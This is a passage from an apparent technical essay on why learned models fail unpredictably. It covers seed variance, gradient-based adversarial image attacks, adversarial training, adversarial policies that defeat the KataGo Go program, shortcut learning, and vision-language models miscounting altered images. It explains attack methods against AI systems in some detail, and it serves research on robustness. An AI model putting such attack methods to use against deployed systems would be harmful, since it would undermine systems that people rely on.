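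Jordan refines these findings by showing that much of the variation between seeds on an ordinary test set is noise from the limited number of test images. Across 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet, the estimated standard deviation in true accuracy was only 0.034 percentage points. On a set of sketches of the same kinds of object, it was 0.257 points, so a group of 50 networks would typically include two that differ by more than a point. Networks trained with different seeds are therefore nearly interchangeable on data from the training source but become less so as the data change, though Jordan did not find out why. In medical imaging, *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) uses simulations to show that variation between seeds increases the evidence needed to claim that one model beats another.

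The largest differences appear in robustness to small input changes, which accuracy doesn't measure. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks to read handwritten digits, changing only the seed. Their accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. For each network, a program then tried to prove, for each of 100 images, that changing the pixels by less than a small limit could not alter the answer. It succeeded for 54.3 percent of the images on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points between networks. The program had five minutes for each image, so a missing proof doesn't always mean that a harmful change exists. But developers who chose among these ten networks by accuracy would have been choosing their robustness almost at random.

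### Novelty and error

The best objection to this argument is that models usually do well on inputs that were not in their training data. Developers train them to generalize, and Madala and Do point out that a model may correctly handle a situation that was unknown to the engineers. Some theory also supports the objection. *Into the danger zone* (2026) finds that, for some very smooth functions of many variables, a model can extrapolate stably beyond its training domain, over increasingly large domains. But this result depends on an assumption about the function being learned. Whether a lane is open doesn't look like a smooth function of the pixels, since a few distant cones can reverse the right answer while changing very little of the image.

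The overall error rate inside the envelope depends on how many inputs are new and on how the model does on each kind:

P(error | E) = P(N | E) × P(error | N, E) + P(not N | E) × P(error | not N, E)

If 1 percent of inputs are new and the model gets 5 percent of those wrong, novelty accounts for one error per 2,000 inputs. Whether that is acceptable depends on the consequences of those errors.

Many inputs that look strange to a person are not in N, because every copy of the model would give the same correct answer. On any input in N, some copies must be wrong. If 90 percent of copies call a lane open and 10 percent call it closed, a copy chosen at random has at least a 10 percent chance of being wrong, though the copy in the car may well be right. Agreement does not prove that the copies are correct, since they may all have learned the same shortcut, and a deliberate search can produce adversarial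 examples from familiar images.

Checking v(x) against a list puts no upper limit on P(N | E), the probability that an input inside the envelope is new to the model. This is the case against relying on the envelope, and it holds even if learned models seldom fail and handle most new inputs correctly. Envelopes can still be useful, since a ban on driving over ice shortens the stopping distance whatever the model has learned.

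Narrowing the envelope can increase the share of inputs that are new to the model. Suppose a car's model receives 1,000 images. Of the 900 taken in daytime, 9 are new to the model, and of the 100 taken at night, 10 are new, so the overall share is 1.9 percent. If a regulator then allows the car to drive only at night, to keep it away from heavy traffic, the envelope is smaller but the share rises to 10 percent.

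## Adversarial images and Go positions found by deliberate search

A test set measures how a model does on inputs that arrive by chance. An attacker can instead search for an input that makes the model fail, and with image classifiers the search usually finds one very close to an image the model classifies correctly. Such an input is called an adversarial example if a person would see nothing difficult in it.

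Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, gave these inputs their name. They took an image x that a network classified correctly, chose a wrong label l, and looked for the smallest change r that would make the network give x + r that label. Finding the exact minimum is hard, so they had a computer minimise

c|r| + loss(x + r, l)

The loss is small when the network favours the wrong label, and the constant c sets the penalty for large changes. The search keeps every pixel within its normal range, so x + r is always a valid image. If x shows a permitted road in permitted weather, so does x + r.

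The search succeeded on every image tried. It altered randomly chosen photographs so that AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time, labelled all of them "ostrich", with an average change of about 0.65 percent of the range from black to white. Random noise did far less harm. On one small digit-reading network, changes found by search, with an average size of 0.058, reduced accuracy to zero, while random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors and noise of size 0.3 caused an error rate of 5 percent.

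Some of the altered images also fooled networks not used in the search. Images made to fool one digit-recognition network caused errors in a smaller network 20.3 percent of the time, and some fooled networks trained on entirely different examples. *Universal adversarial perturbations*, a 2016 paper, describes single, almost invisible patterns that make a classifier mislabel most natural images when added to them. Comparing retrained copies of a model would miss any error that all the copies share.

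### How many tiny changes add up

The simplest explanation comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Take a linear model that judges whether a lane is open by computing a score from the n numbers in an image:

s(x) = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + … + w_n x_n + b

A positive score means "open". Suppose an attacker may change each number by at most e. To lower the score as much as possible, the attacker subtracts e wherever the weight is positive and adds e wherever it is negative. Each number then lowers the score by e times the size of its weight, and the total is

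e(|w_1| + |w_2| + … + |w_n|) = e n m

where m is the average size of a weight. The limit on each change stays the same as images get larger, but the effect on the score grows with n.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. If the attacker changes each by one grey level in 255, which nobody could see, e is 1/255 and the score moves by about 590m. Suppose m is 0.01 and the score starts at 3, which by the usual conversion means 95 percent confidence that the lane is open. The attack lowers the score by 5.9, to −2.9, and the model is now about 95 percent confident that the lane is closed.

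Moving each number up or down one level by coin toss would have almost no effect. If all the weights are the same size, the typical shift is e m √n, or about 0.015, because most of the changes cancel out. The attacker's shift is 388 times as large because every change pushes in the same direction.

Neural networks aren't linear, but many common designs are close to linear over short distances. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore used the network's local slope in place of the weights:

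r = e · sign(∇ₓ loss)

The symbol ∇ₓ stands for the slope of the loss with respect to each number in the image, and a computer can calculate all these slopes in one pass. Changing a photograph by the size of the smallest bit in an 8-bit image changed how GoogLeNet, another leading classifier, labeled it. A larger change to images of handwritten digits was visible but left the digits easy to read. One network misclassified 89.4 percent of these altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent.

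This account correctly predicts that simple linear models are vulnerable too. One trained to distinguish 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6 percent on ordinary images and 99 percent on adversarial ones. But the account doesn't explain why training gives so much weight to patterns that people don't notice.

### Useful patterns and ordinary errors

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that models use these patterns because they help predict the right answer. Let y be +1 or −1 for the correct class, and let g(x) measure how strongly a feature appears in an image. The feature is useful if the average of y·g(x) is clearly above zero. It is robust if the average stays above zero after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every image. Ordinary training rewards useful features whether or not they are robust.

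They tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They gave each training image a random new label, such as "cat" for a picture of a dog, then altered the image very slightly until an ordinary network classified it under that label. To a person, the resulting collection looks like photographs with the wrong labels. A new network trained on it nevertheless classified 63.3 percent of normal test photographs correctly, compared with 95.3 percent after normal training and 10 percent for guessing.

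A little of that score could have come from visible features that the alterations happened to affect. In a harder version, all images in a class received the same wrong label, so relying on visible features would have led the new network to wrong answers. It still scored 43.7 percent, so the tiny alterations must have contained information that a classifier can use to recognize real cats.

This is strong evidence that some adversarial examples exploit useful patterns, though Ilyas and colleagues note that another researcher has built some that don't. The patterns may also be less foreign to people than they first seemed. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people guessed the computer's label more often than chance for most adversarial images. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023)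 reports that averaging the changes computed for several networks can reveal recognisable shapes, such as a frog.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue that nearby errors should not be surprising in a model that makes any errors on noisy images. Add random noise with standard deviation σ to every number in an image, and let μ be the share of noisy copies that the model gets wrong. For a linear model, the distance from the original image to the nearest error is

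d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1 percent, d is about 0.23. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so a typical noisy copy lies σ√3072, or about 5.54, from the original. The nearest error is more than 20 times closer. Ford and colleagues measured these distances for several networks and found that most results were close to the formula.

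A theorem strengthens the link for images that already contain noise. For any model with error rate μ on these images, half of them must lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. With σ still at 0.1, raising that limit from 0.23 to 0.5 would require cutting the error rate by a factor of about 35,000, to about one in 3.5 million.

These explanations are largely compatible, since small changes can add up and also exploit useful patterns. Researchers still disagree about the underlying cause. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes that adversarial examples arise because networks represent more features than they have neurons, and *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) offers another account. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, collecting more data from the same source won't remove the problem, because the fragile patterns are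 part of the data.

### Adversarial training

The main defence is to train the model on attacks against itself. Ordinary training lowers the average loss on the images as they are. Adversarial training lowers the average loss after the worst change an attacker could make within a set limit:

minimise over θ: (1/n) Σ max ℓ( f(x_i + r; θ), y_i ), with every entry of r between −e and e

The computer attacks the current model, adjusts the parameters to do better on the altered images, and repeats. An early version by Goodfellow and colleagues reduced the digit network's error rate under attack from 89.4 to 17.9 percent. Training with random noise instead left the error rate at 86 percent or more.

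A defence that withstands one attack may fail against a better one. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) counts 18 proposed defences that later work showed to be weaker than reported. Researchers now usually test with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (September 2026) describes it as the standard tool of RobustBench, the main public leaderboard. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that when AutoAttack's creators tested more than 50 defended models, they often found robust accuracy more than 10 percentage points below the published figure.

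The table gives the results *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports for the most robust model on each of three RobustBench tests. The last column is the best accuracy of any model not trained to resist attacks.

| Photographs | Largest change to each number | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, under attack | Best ordinary model, unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 8 levels in 255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
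| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8 levels in 255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 4 levels in 255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

The best ImageNet model on the leaderboard gets more than a third of images wrong under attack, after a decade of work on the problem. The newest model listed dates from 2024, so better ones may exist elsewhere. Adversarial training, which makes networks more robust, also lowers their accuracy on unaltered images. In Bunzel's comparisons of networks with identical designs, the average drop was between 4 and 14 points, depending on the test.

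Training a model to resist one kind of change gives little assurance that it will resist others. Gilmer and colleagues altered only the background of each image, leaving the digit easy to read, and the accuracy of the best defended digit classifier of the time fell to zero. Randomly drawn lines across the image fooled it after a median of six tries. *Auto-ART* describes a later comparison of 16 models under nine types of attack, in which accuracy against the worst attack was below random guessing.

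Adversarial training can make a model worse in ordinary conditions. Ford and colleagues found that it helped a CIFAR-10 network with blurred and noisy images but made it much worse in simulated fog. Under the most severe change in contrast, its accuracy was 55 percent, compared with 86 percent for a normally trained network. Waymo's cars are allowed to drive in fog, so a developer who defended a lane model against invisible changes would need to check that it still worked in fog.

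### Go, where the rules define every input

Nobody can say exactly which arrays of numbers count as photographs of a road, so an adversarial image could be outside the domain in some way that no list covers. In the board game Go, the rules define the permitted inputs exactly. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and any position they can reach by legal moves is permitted. There are roughly 10^172 possible positions, but a simple program can check whether a move is legal.

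KataGo is a free Go program that learned by playing against itself and plays far better than any person. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search examines possible continuations before each move. The search can correct some of the network's mistakes, which makes KataGo a harder target than an image classifier.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program to beat KataGo. The attacker played repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When planning, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run that network on any position but did not use its internal parameters. They started with early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as the attacker improved.

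The first attacker won 99.9 percent of games when KataGo played without search, by getting it to pass too early. The game ends when both players pass, and the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules KataGo used in training. The researchers then added a hand-written rule about when KataGo could pass, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

The researchers repeated the training against the repaired program and got a different attack. The new attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. (A group of stones is captured when it has no empty point next to it.) For most of the game, KataGo's estimated chance of winning is above 99 percent. Often the estimate collapses only one move before the capture, too late to save the stones.

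The ring attack won all 1,048 games against the repaired KataGo playing without search. It won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against the original version examining 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. It still won 72 percent of 50 games when that version examined ten million positions per move, which takes more than an hour per move on good home hardware. Training the attacker used about 14 percent as much computing as had gone into KataGo.

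The attacker is a poor Go player that loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo because it has learned about one weakness. A Go expert among the researchers learned the method by studying the attacker's games, then won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online without computer help. The expert won even after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, a very large advantage. Other people have since used the ring attack against several other leading Go programs.

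KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals had used it as a playing partner and for analysis. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before. A huge number of ordinary games, all inside the domain, had not revealed them.

### Attempts to repair KataGo

From December 2022, KataGo's developer started a small share of its training games from ring positions. The original attack soon stopped working, but after Wang and colleagues trained their attacker further, it won 47 percent of games against the improved program.

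Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence after another year of training, along with two of their own. The first was to alternate between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The second was to use a different type of network. KataGo's network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board step by step, and its developer had suggested that this might be why it misjudges large rings. So they trained a new Go program using a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

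| Program under attack | Positions examined per move | Games won by the ring attack |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, no defence | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo trained on ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo trained on ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Every defence failed against a newly trained attacker. Most of the successful attacks again used rings, with a different shape or different stones inside. People find these variations equally easy to handle, but training a program to defend against one did little to protect it against the next. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated attack that makes KataGo needlessly give away two stones. It won 91 percent of games when KataGo searched less.

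The defences did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, one new attacker won 81 percent of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move but only 4 percent when it examined 4,096. Defending against any fixed attack also took little computing. In the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them, so Tseng and colleagues suggest that faster ways of generating varied attacks might eventually produce a robust program.

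The vision transformer also failed, so the type of network is unlikely to be the cause. Self-play is a more likely cause, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may rarely see the positions it would need to correct its mistake. If so, KataGo's training data had too few examples from one part of a perfectly defined domain.

Researchers have since found similar weaknesses elsewhere. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes attacks on a network that interprets error signals in quantum computers. Adversarial training cut the attacker's success rate from 91.2 to 16.2 percent, but a retrained attacker found a new weak point. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) studies a program for a game in which players cannot see each other's positions. The program earned a reward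 of 240 when paired with itself and 4.6 with a partner trained to expose its weaknesses. It relied on both players moving clockwise around each other.

### When nobody is searching

Gilmer and colleagues object that much of this research has little to do with real security. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning. Signs also blow down in the wind, and pedestrians wear shirts with road signs printed on them, so the car has to cope with both anyway. An attacker could also wait for an unaltered image that the model gets wrong, which is easier if a defence has lowered the model's ordinary accuracy.

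The objection is even stronger for a car with no opponent, because no one selects weather and traffic to make it fail. In the linear example, random changes of one grey level typically moved the score by 0.015. Flipping the answer required a shift of 3, about 200 times as large, which chance would never produce. Errors caused by invisible pixel changes are therefore poor evidence of how often a car will misread a road.

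Adversarial images and Go positions are good evidence against inferring a limit on the worst error in a domain from a low average error there. If a model's average loss is ε, then at most a share ε/t of inputs can have a loss of t or more. This limits how common bad errors are, but not how bad they can be or how easily someone could find them. Gilmer and colleagues cite an artificial dataset on which an attacker could reliably find errors in a model that failed on fewer than one test input in 100 million. KataGo, a program that is superhuman on average, shows the same thing in a domain with exact boundaries.

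How much this matters depends on who or what chooses the inputs. Spam filters, malware detectors and Go programs face opponents who choose inputs to defeat them. The developers of these systems should assume that anyone who can query the model at length may find a reliable way to beat it, and that others can copy the method, as human players did with the ring attack. A proof that no small change to an input can alter the model's answer would help, but only against the changes it covers.

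In Gilmer and colleagues' paper, co-author Goodfellow separately argues that developers should weigh ordinary errors against errors under attack according to how often they expect an attacker. Suppose the best ordinary model in Bunzel's CIFAR-10 figures is right on 99.5 percent of unaltered images and on none of the attacked ones. The most robust model, which is right on 93.6 percent of unaltered images and 75.3 percent of attacked ones, makes fewer errors overall only if attackers supply more than about 7 percent of the images. This calculation counts all errors equally, so the threshold would be lower if attackers could choose the moments when an error does the most harm.

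For a system without an opponent, such as a car in normal traffic, what matters most is how often it meets inputs that expose a weakness. A weakness that ordinary inputs almost never reach may do no harm for years, as KataGo's did. Its developers can't conclude that the weakness is absent, and a change in operation may make those inputs common. A car that had learned to expect one local driving habit might do well until the company entered a city with a different one, much like the game program that relied on its partner moving clockwise. Some unaltered photographs also reliably make models err.

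A search can find a model's weak points even when no opponent is looking for them. Gilmer and colleagues connect adversarial examples to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it. Suppose a car's planning software compares thousands of possible routes through a junction and picks the one that a learned model rates safest. If the model badly overrates a few routes, the software will tend to pick one of them, even if the model is accurate on the average route.

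## Shortcuts that fail on ordinary but rare combinations

Models also fail on ordinary, unaltered photographs. A common cause is a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not what the task is about. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) argues that many seemingly unrelated failures of neural networks come from shortcuts. Animals use shortcuts too. Rats see colour poorly, but in one experiment they seemed to find their way through a maze by telling colours apart, when they were actually smelling the paint on the walls.

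### How a model learns a shortcut

Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, every star was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers changed the positions, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned where the objects were, not their shape. Since the moons were smaller, it could also have used the number of white pixels. Rules based on shape, position or pixel count all fit the training pictures equally well, although a person looking at those pictures assumes that shape is what matters.

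Position and shape coincided in all of those pictures, so a rule based on either one fit the data. More often, two features coincide in all but a few cases. Suppose the developers of the lane model collect 1,000 images. In 950 of them, the lane is closed exactly when a roadworks truck is in view. In the other 50, either a crew has closed the lane with cones and driven off, or a truck has stopped beside an open lane.

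A truck is large and easy to detect, while a distant cone covers only a few pixels, so responding to the truck lowers the average error fastest. A model that uses only the truck gets 950 images right and 50 wrong, which is 95 percent accuracy overall but 0 percent on the rare group.

The held-out test images come from the same source and have the same 95 to 5 split, so the model also scores about 95 percent on them. Suppose a second model relies on cones and, because cones are hard to see, classifies about 94 percent of the images in each group correctly. Developers who choose by test accuracy will pick the truck model.

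If r is the share of images encountered on the road that show a truck without a closure or a closure without a truck, the truck model's accuracy is 1 − r. If road crews change their habits so that r rises from 5 to 30 percent, the truck model's accuracy drops from 95 to 70 percent, while the cone model's stays at 94 percent. Every one of these images can show a permitted road in permitted weather, so checking them against the operating envelope would not reveal the change.

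A large network can then memorise the 50 exceptions one by one. It gets every training image right but has learned nothing that helps with the next closed lane without a truck.

### Birds, faces and chest X-rays

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a dataset with this structure, called Waterbirds, in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of one collection of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds from another, placing most waterbirds on water and most landbirds on land. The task was to name the type of bird, and the background was the shortcut.

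They also used two existing datasets. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the task was to tell blond hair from dark, and the shortcut was the person's gender. In MultiNLI, the task was to judge whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, and the shortcut was a word such as "never", which often appears in contradictions. The table gives results for networks trained in the ordinary way.

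| Dataset | Training examples | Smallest group | Average accuracy | Accuracy on worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4,795 | 56 (waterbirds on land) | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| CelebA | 162,770 | 1,387 (blond men) | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI | 206,175 | 1,521 (second sentence follows, with a negation) | 82.5% | 65.7% |

The networks got at least 99.9 percent of the training examples right in every group, so their training scores didn't show the problem. The average test scores barely showed it either, since the worst group on Waterbirds makes up only 1.2 percent of the training data.

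When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training the Waterbirds network early, before it could memorise the exceptions, its average accuracy was 93.8 percent, but its accuracy on the worst group was only 6.7 percent. That is close to the truck model's zero, and it is good evidence that the network learns the background first. With full training it also learns something about the birds, but its 60 percent accuracy on the worst group is not much better than the 50 percent expected from guessing between two answers.

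Waterbirds is artificial, and its makers decided how often bird and background would match, but natural photographs contain similar coincidences. Cows, for example, usually stand on grass. Geirhos and colleagues describe work by Beery and colleagues in which classifiers that seemed to recognise cows well failed when the cow was somewhere unexpected, such as a beach. A network can also make the opposite error and label an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep.

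Geirhos and colleagues also describe a network, reported by Zech and colleagues, that detected pneumonia well in chest X-rays from a number of hospitals but surprisingly badly in X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan. Pneumonia was more common at some hospitals, so the network could predict it reasonably well without learning much about the disease.

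Suppose hospitals A and B each supply 1,000 X-rays, and 300 of A's patients and 10 of B's have pneumonia. A model that uses only the hospital gives all of A's patients the same high score and all of B's the same low one, so it can't separate the sick from the healthy within either hospital. But when one sick and one healthy patient are picked at random from the combined group, the model ranks the sick one higher 57 percent of the time and ties 42 percent of the time. The usual measure counts a tie as half a success, which gives the model a score of 78 percent, compared with 50 for guessing.

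Someone defining an envelope for such a network could list approved hospitals once they knew about the token. Before that, they would have had no reason to think the hospital mattered if the X-rays looked alike to a radiologist.

### Training on named groups

If developers know which features tend to coincide, they can change what training rewards. Sagawa and colleagues divided the examples into groups, such as waterbirds on land, and lowered the average loss of whichever group was doing worst, not the average over all examples:

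minimise over θ: the largest, over all groups g, of (1/n_g) Σ ℓ( f(x_i; θ), y_i )

Here n_g is the number of examples in group g, and the sum covers only those examples. The method is called group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO. A model that relies on the background no longer does well by this measure, however rare waterbirds on land are.

Group DRO did little at first, and worst-group accuracy on CelebA stayed at 41.1 percent. A large network can memorise every training example, so the training loss falls to almost zero in every group, leaving almost no error to correct in the worst one. Sagawa and colleagues therefore had to prevent memorisation, for example by stopping training early. Worst-group accuracy then reached 86.0 percent on Waterbirds, 88.3 percent on CelebA and 77.7 percent on MultiNLI. Average accuracy was 1 to 4 points lower than with ordinary training.

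This is a large improvement with a small drawback, but the method needs a group label for every training example. Somebody has to suspect that the background matters, then record it for each bird along with the bird's type. The model doesn't need these labels once deployed, but developers typically also use them to decide when to stop training, by tracking the worst group's accuracy on a separate set of images.

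Group DRO works much less well when some group labels are missing. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) tests this on Waterbirds. Group DRO got 83 percent of the rare group right with all the labels, but with only some of them it did no better than ordinary training, which got 60 percent. A method designed for missing labels did better but fell 18 points short of group DRO with full labels.

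Naming the right group may not be enough, because the makeup of a group can change. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within the rare Waterbirds group without changing the group's definition. Most existing methods lost a notable amount of worst-group accuracy, and one that had done very well on the original data dropped by about 34.7 percent. The paper's new method did better, but it also starts from named groups.

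Group-robust training therefore has much the same limit as an operating envelope, because both work only on conditions that someone has written down. If a developer knows that trucks and closures usually coincide, it would help to label the exceptions, collect more of them or test them separately. If nobody has noticed a coincidence, the developer doesn't know which groups to define, and each extra feature that might matter multiplies the number of groups that need examples.

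### Unaltered photographs that defeat models

One way to find a model's failures without naming their cause is to collect many photographs and keep the ones it gets wrong. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) did this for 200 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They chose classes where a mistake would be egregious, such as calling a Persian cat a candle, and left out pairs of similar dog breeds.

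ImageNet-A is a collection of 7,500 photographs chosen because image classifiers got them wrong. To build it, researchers downloaded photographs that users of sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr had already labelled, and ran two versions of the ResNet-50 classifier on ten different crops of each one. They discarded a photograph if either network classified any crop correctly or gave the correct class more than 15 percent confidence. They then limited how often the same misclassification could appear and picked clear images by hand. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 remained after the classifier test, 1,452 after the limit on repeats and 80 after the selection by hand.

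Ordinary classifiers get about 90 percent or more of the usual ImageNet photographs of these classes right. On ImageNet-A, a newly trained ResNet-50 got 2.17 percent. Other designs also did badly, even though the filter was built around ResNet-50 and they played no part in it. A DenseNet-121 got around 2 percent, and the best result in the paper was 28.2 percent, from a vision transformer. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate human accuracy at about 90 percent, based on the graduate students who worked on the dataset.

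A review of tens of thousands of candidate images concluded that many classifier errors came from the objects' surroundings. Classifiers associated snow with shovels, feeders with hummingbirds and dumpsters with garbage trucks. The predicted labels for successive frames of a swimming alligator included cliff, lynx and fox squirrel.

The usual remedies of the time helped little. Adversarial training lowered ResNet-50's score to 1.68 percent. Several ways of distorting or mixing the training images raised the score to 7.3 percent at best. Further training on 80 percent of ImageNet-A, which included several thousand images the network had misclassified, did not clearly improve its score on the remaining 20 percent. Pretraining on about ten times as many labelled images raised the score to 11.4 percent.

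The dragonfly figures are a better guide to how often models fail in general than the 2 percent score, which was measured on images chosen because models fail on them. About 11 percent of the uploaded dragonfly photographs passed a very strict filter for such images, so failures of this kind were fairly common in 2019. The standard test set showed few of them because its photographs tend to be simple, clear close-ups.

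Later models have largely solved ImageNet-A. OpenAI's CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, scored about 77 percent in 2021. Google's CoCa, a larger model trained on more data, scored about 90 percent in 2022, which matches the human estimate. Neither model was trained specifically on ImageNet-A. Some of the gain may come from web photographs that resemble the test images, but that isn't a problem for a developer who wants a reliable classifier.

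The ImageNetV2 experiment addressed the simpler question of whether classifiers would do as well on a new sample from the same domain. Researchers repeated ImageNet's original collection process to build a new test set (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). The new images came from the same website and upload period, and the two sets look alike, according to *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022). Classifiers still lost between 11 and 14 percentage points of accuracy on the new set.

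Much of that loss was probably an accident of how the images were selected. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a later estimate by Engstrom and colleagues that the real drop was less than 3.6 percent. The difficulty of the images depended on how the collectors used the judgments of the paid workers who checked the labels, and matching the original required keeping the images those workers found most obvious. ImageNetV2 is thus weak evidence for shortcuts, but better evidence that a description of a domain doesn't determine how hard its inputs are, since a careful team following the same written procedure ended up with a harder set of photographs.

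### Animals with an extra leg

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and outputs text. It has learned far more than an ImageNet classifier, including that dogs have four legs. In almost every photograph of a dog, recalling that fact gives the same answer as counting the legs.

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, separated the two by using an image generator to make pictures of 23 birds with three legs and 68 mammals with five. They checked each picture by hand. They similarly altered logos, flags, chess positions and game boards, and added optical illusions and patterned grids. Then they asked five leading models of early 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

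The models answered every question about unaltered pictures correctly. They were right 2.12 percent of the time on animals with an extra leg, and about 94 percent of their wrong answers gave the usual number of legs. Their accuracy averaged 17.05 percent across all seven kinds of altered picture. Removing the background raised the average to 38.14 percent, so the models relied partly on the surroundings, much as the bird classifiers did.

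The models seem to fail mainly after they have encoded the image. Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of a small open model's image encoder, and it told four-legged from five-legged mammals 95 percent of the time. The complete model did no better than chance, and it answered "four" for more than 99 percent of the five-legged animals. The information was in the network, but the language part hardly used it. Small models can count legs, since Moondream-2B, which was trained to count, got 74 percent of the altered animals right.

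GPT-5 raised the average across the seven kinds to 30.72 percent, but it scored 85 percent on altered chess positions and only 5 percent on altered animals. In a different set of pictures, from *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), GPT-5 again counted well except when the count was unusual.

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid et al., 2026) tested 16 models, including Anthropic's Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, on 554 pairs of pictures. Each pair shows the same subject with a normal and an abnormal number of some part, such as a rabbit with two ears and then with four. Most counts are small, so that difficulty with large numbers alone would not explain the errors.

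| Test | Who answered | Normal pictures | Altered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vo and colleagues, animal legs | Average of five models | 100% | 2.1% |
| *Seeing What Is Actually There*, counting | GPT-5 | 93.2% | 15.1% |
| *Seeing What Is Actually There*, counting | Claude Sonnet 4 | 84.1% | 19.5% |
| Alzahrani and colleagues | Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 47.5% |
| Alzahrani and colleagues | Average of 16 models | 91.6% | 49.5% |
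| Alzahrani and colleagues | People | 98.9% | 97.5% |

The pictures and questions differ between tests, so the rows can't measure progress from one year to the next. In Alzahrani and colleagues' test, the open-weight Gemma-4-31B scored highest, with 64.6 percent on the altered pictures. In about 77 percent of all errors, the models gave the normal count. They missed removed parts more often than added ones, giving the normal count for about two thirds of the pictures with something missing and 22 to 36 percent of those with something added.

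Alzahrani and colleagues switched off the models' ability to reason before answering, so the results probably understate what the models can do in normal use. Switching reasoning on for four open models raised accuracy on the altered pictures by only 3.8 points. Warning the models that some images had been altered raised accuracy by 4.3 points across all 16 models. None of these tests includes the leading models of late 2026, which may do better.

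There are other signs of progress. *Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026), a collection of tasks chosen because models do badly on them, reports gains of 13 to 19 points from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 in each of three broad categories, and 21 to 31 points from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro. In *Testing Gemini 3 Pro*, Batra (2025) found that the model correctly counted the legs of a six-legged cat and passed three similar tests. That is weak evidence, because the cat was a crude drawing of ovals and lines with the words "Count carefully!" underneath.

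By contrast, *CDH-Bench* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that even strong models frequently gave the common-sense answer when a picture contradicted it. It tested eight systems, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, on 300 pairs of pictures. The pairs cover counting as well as things like blue bananas and mice that hunt cats.

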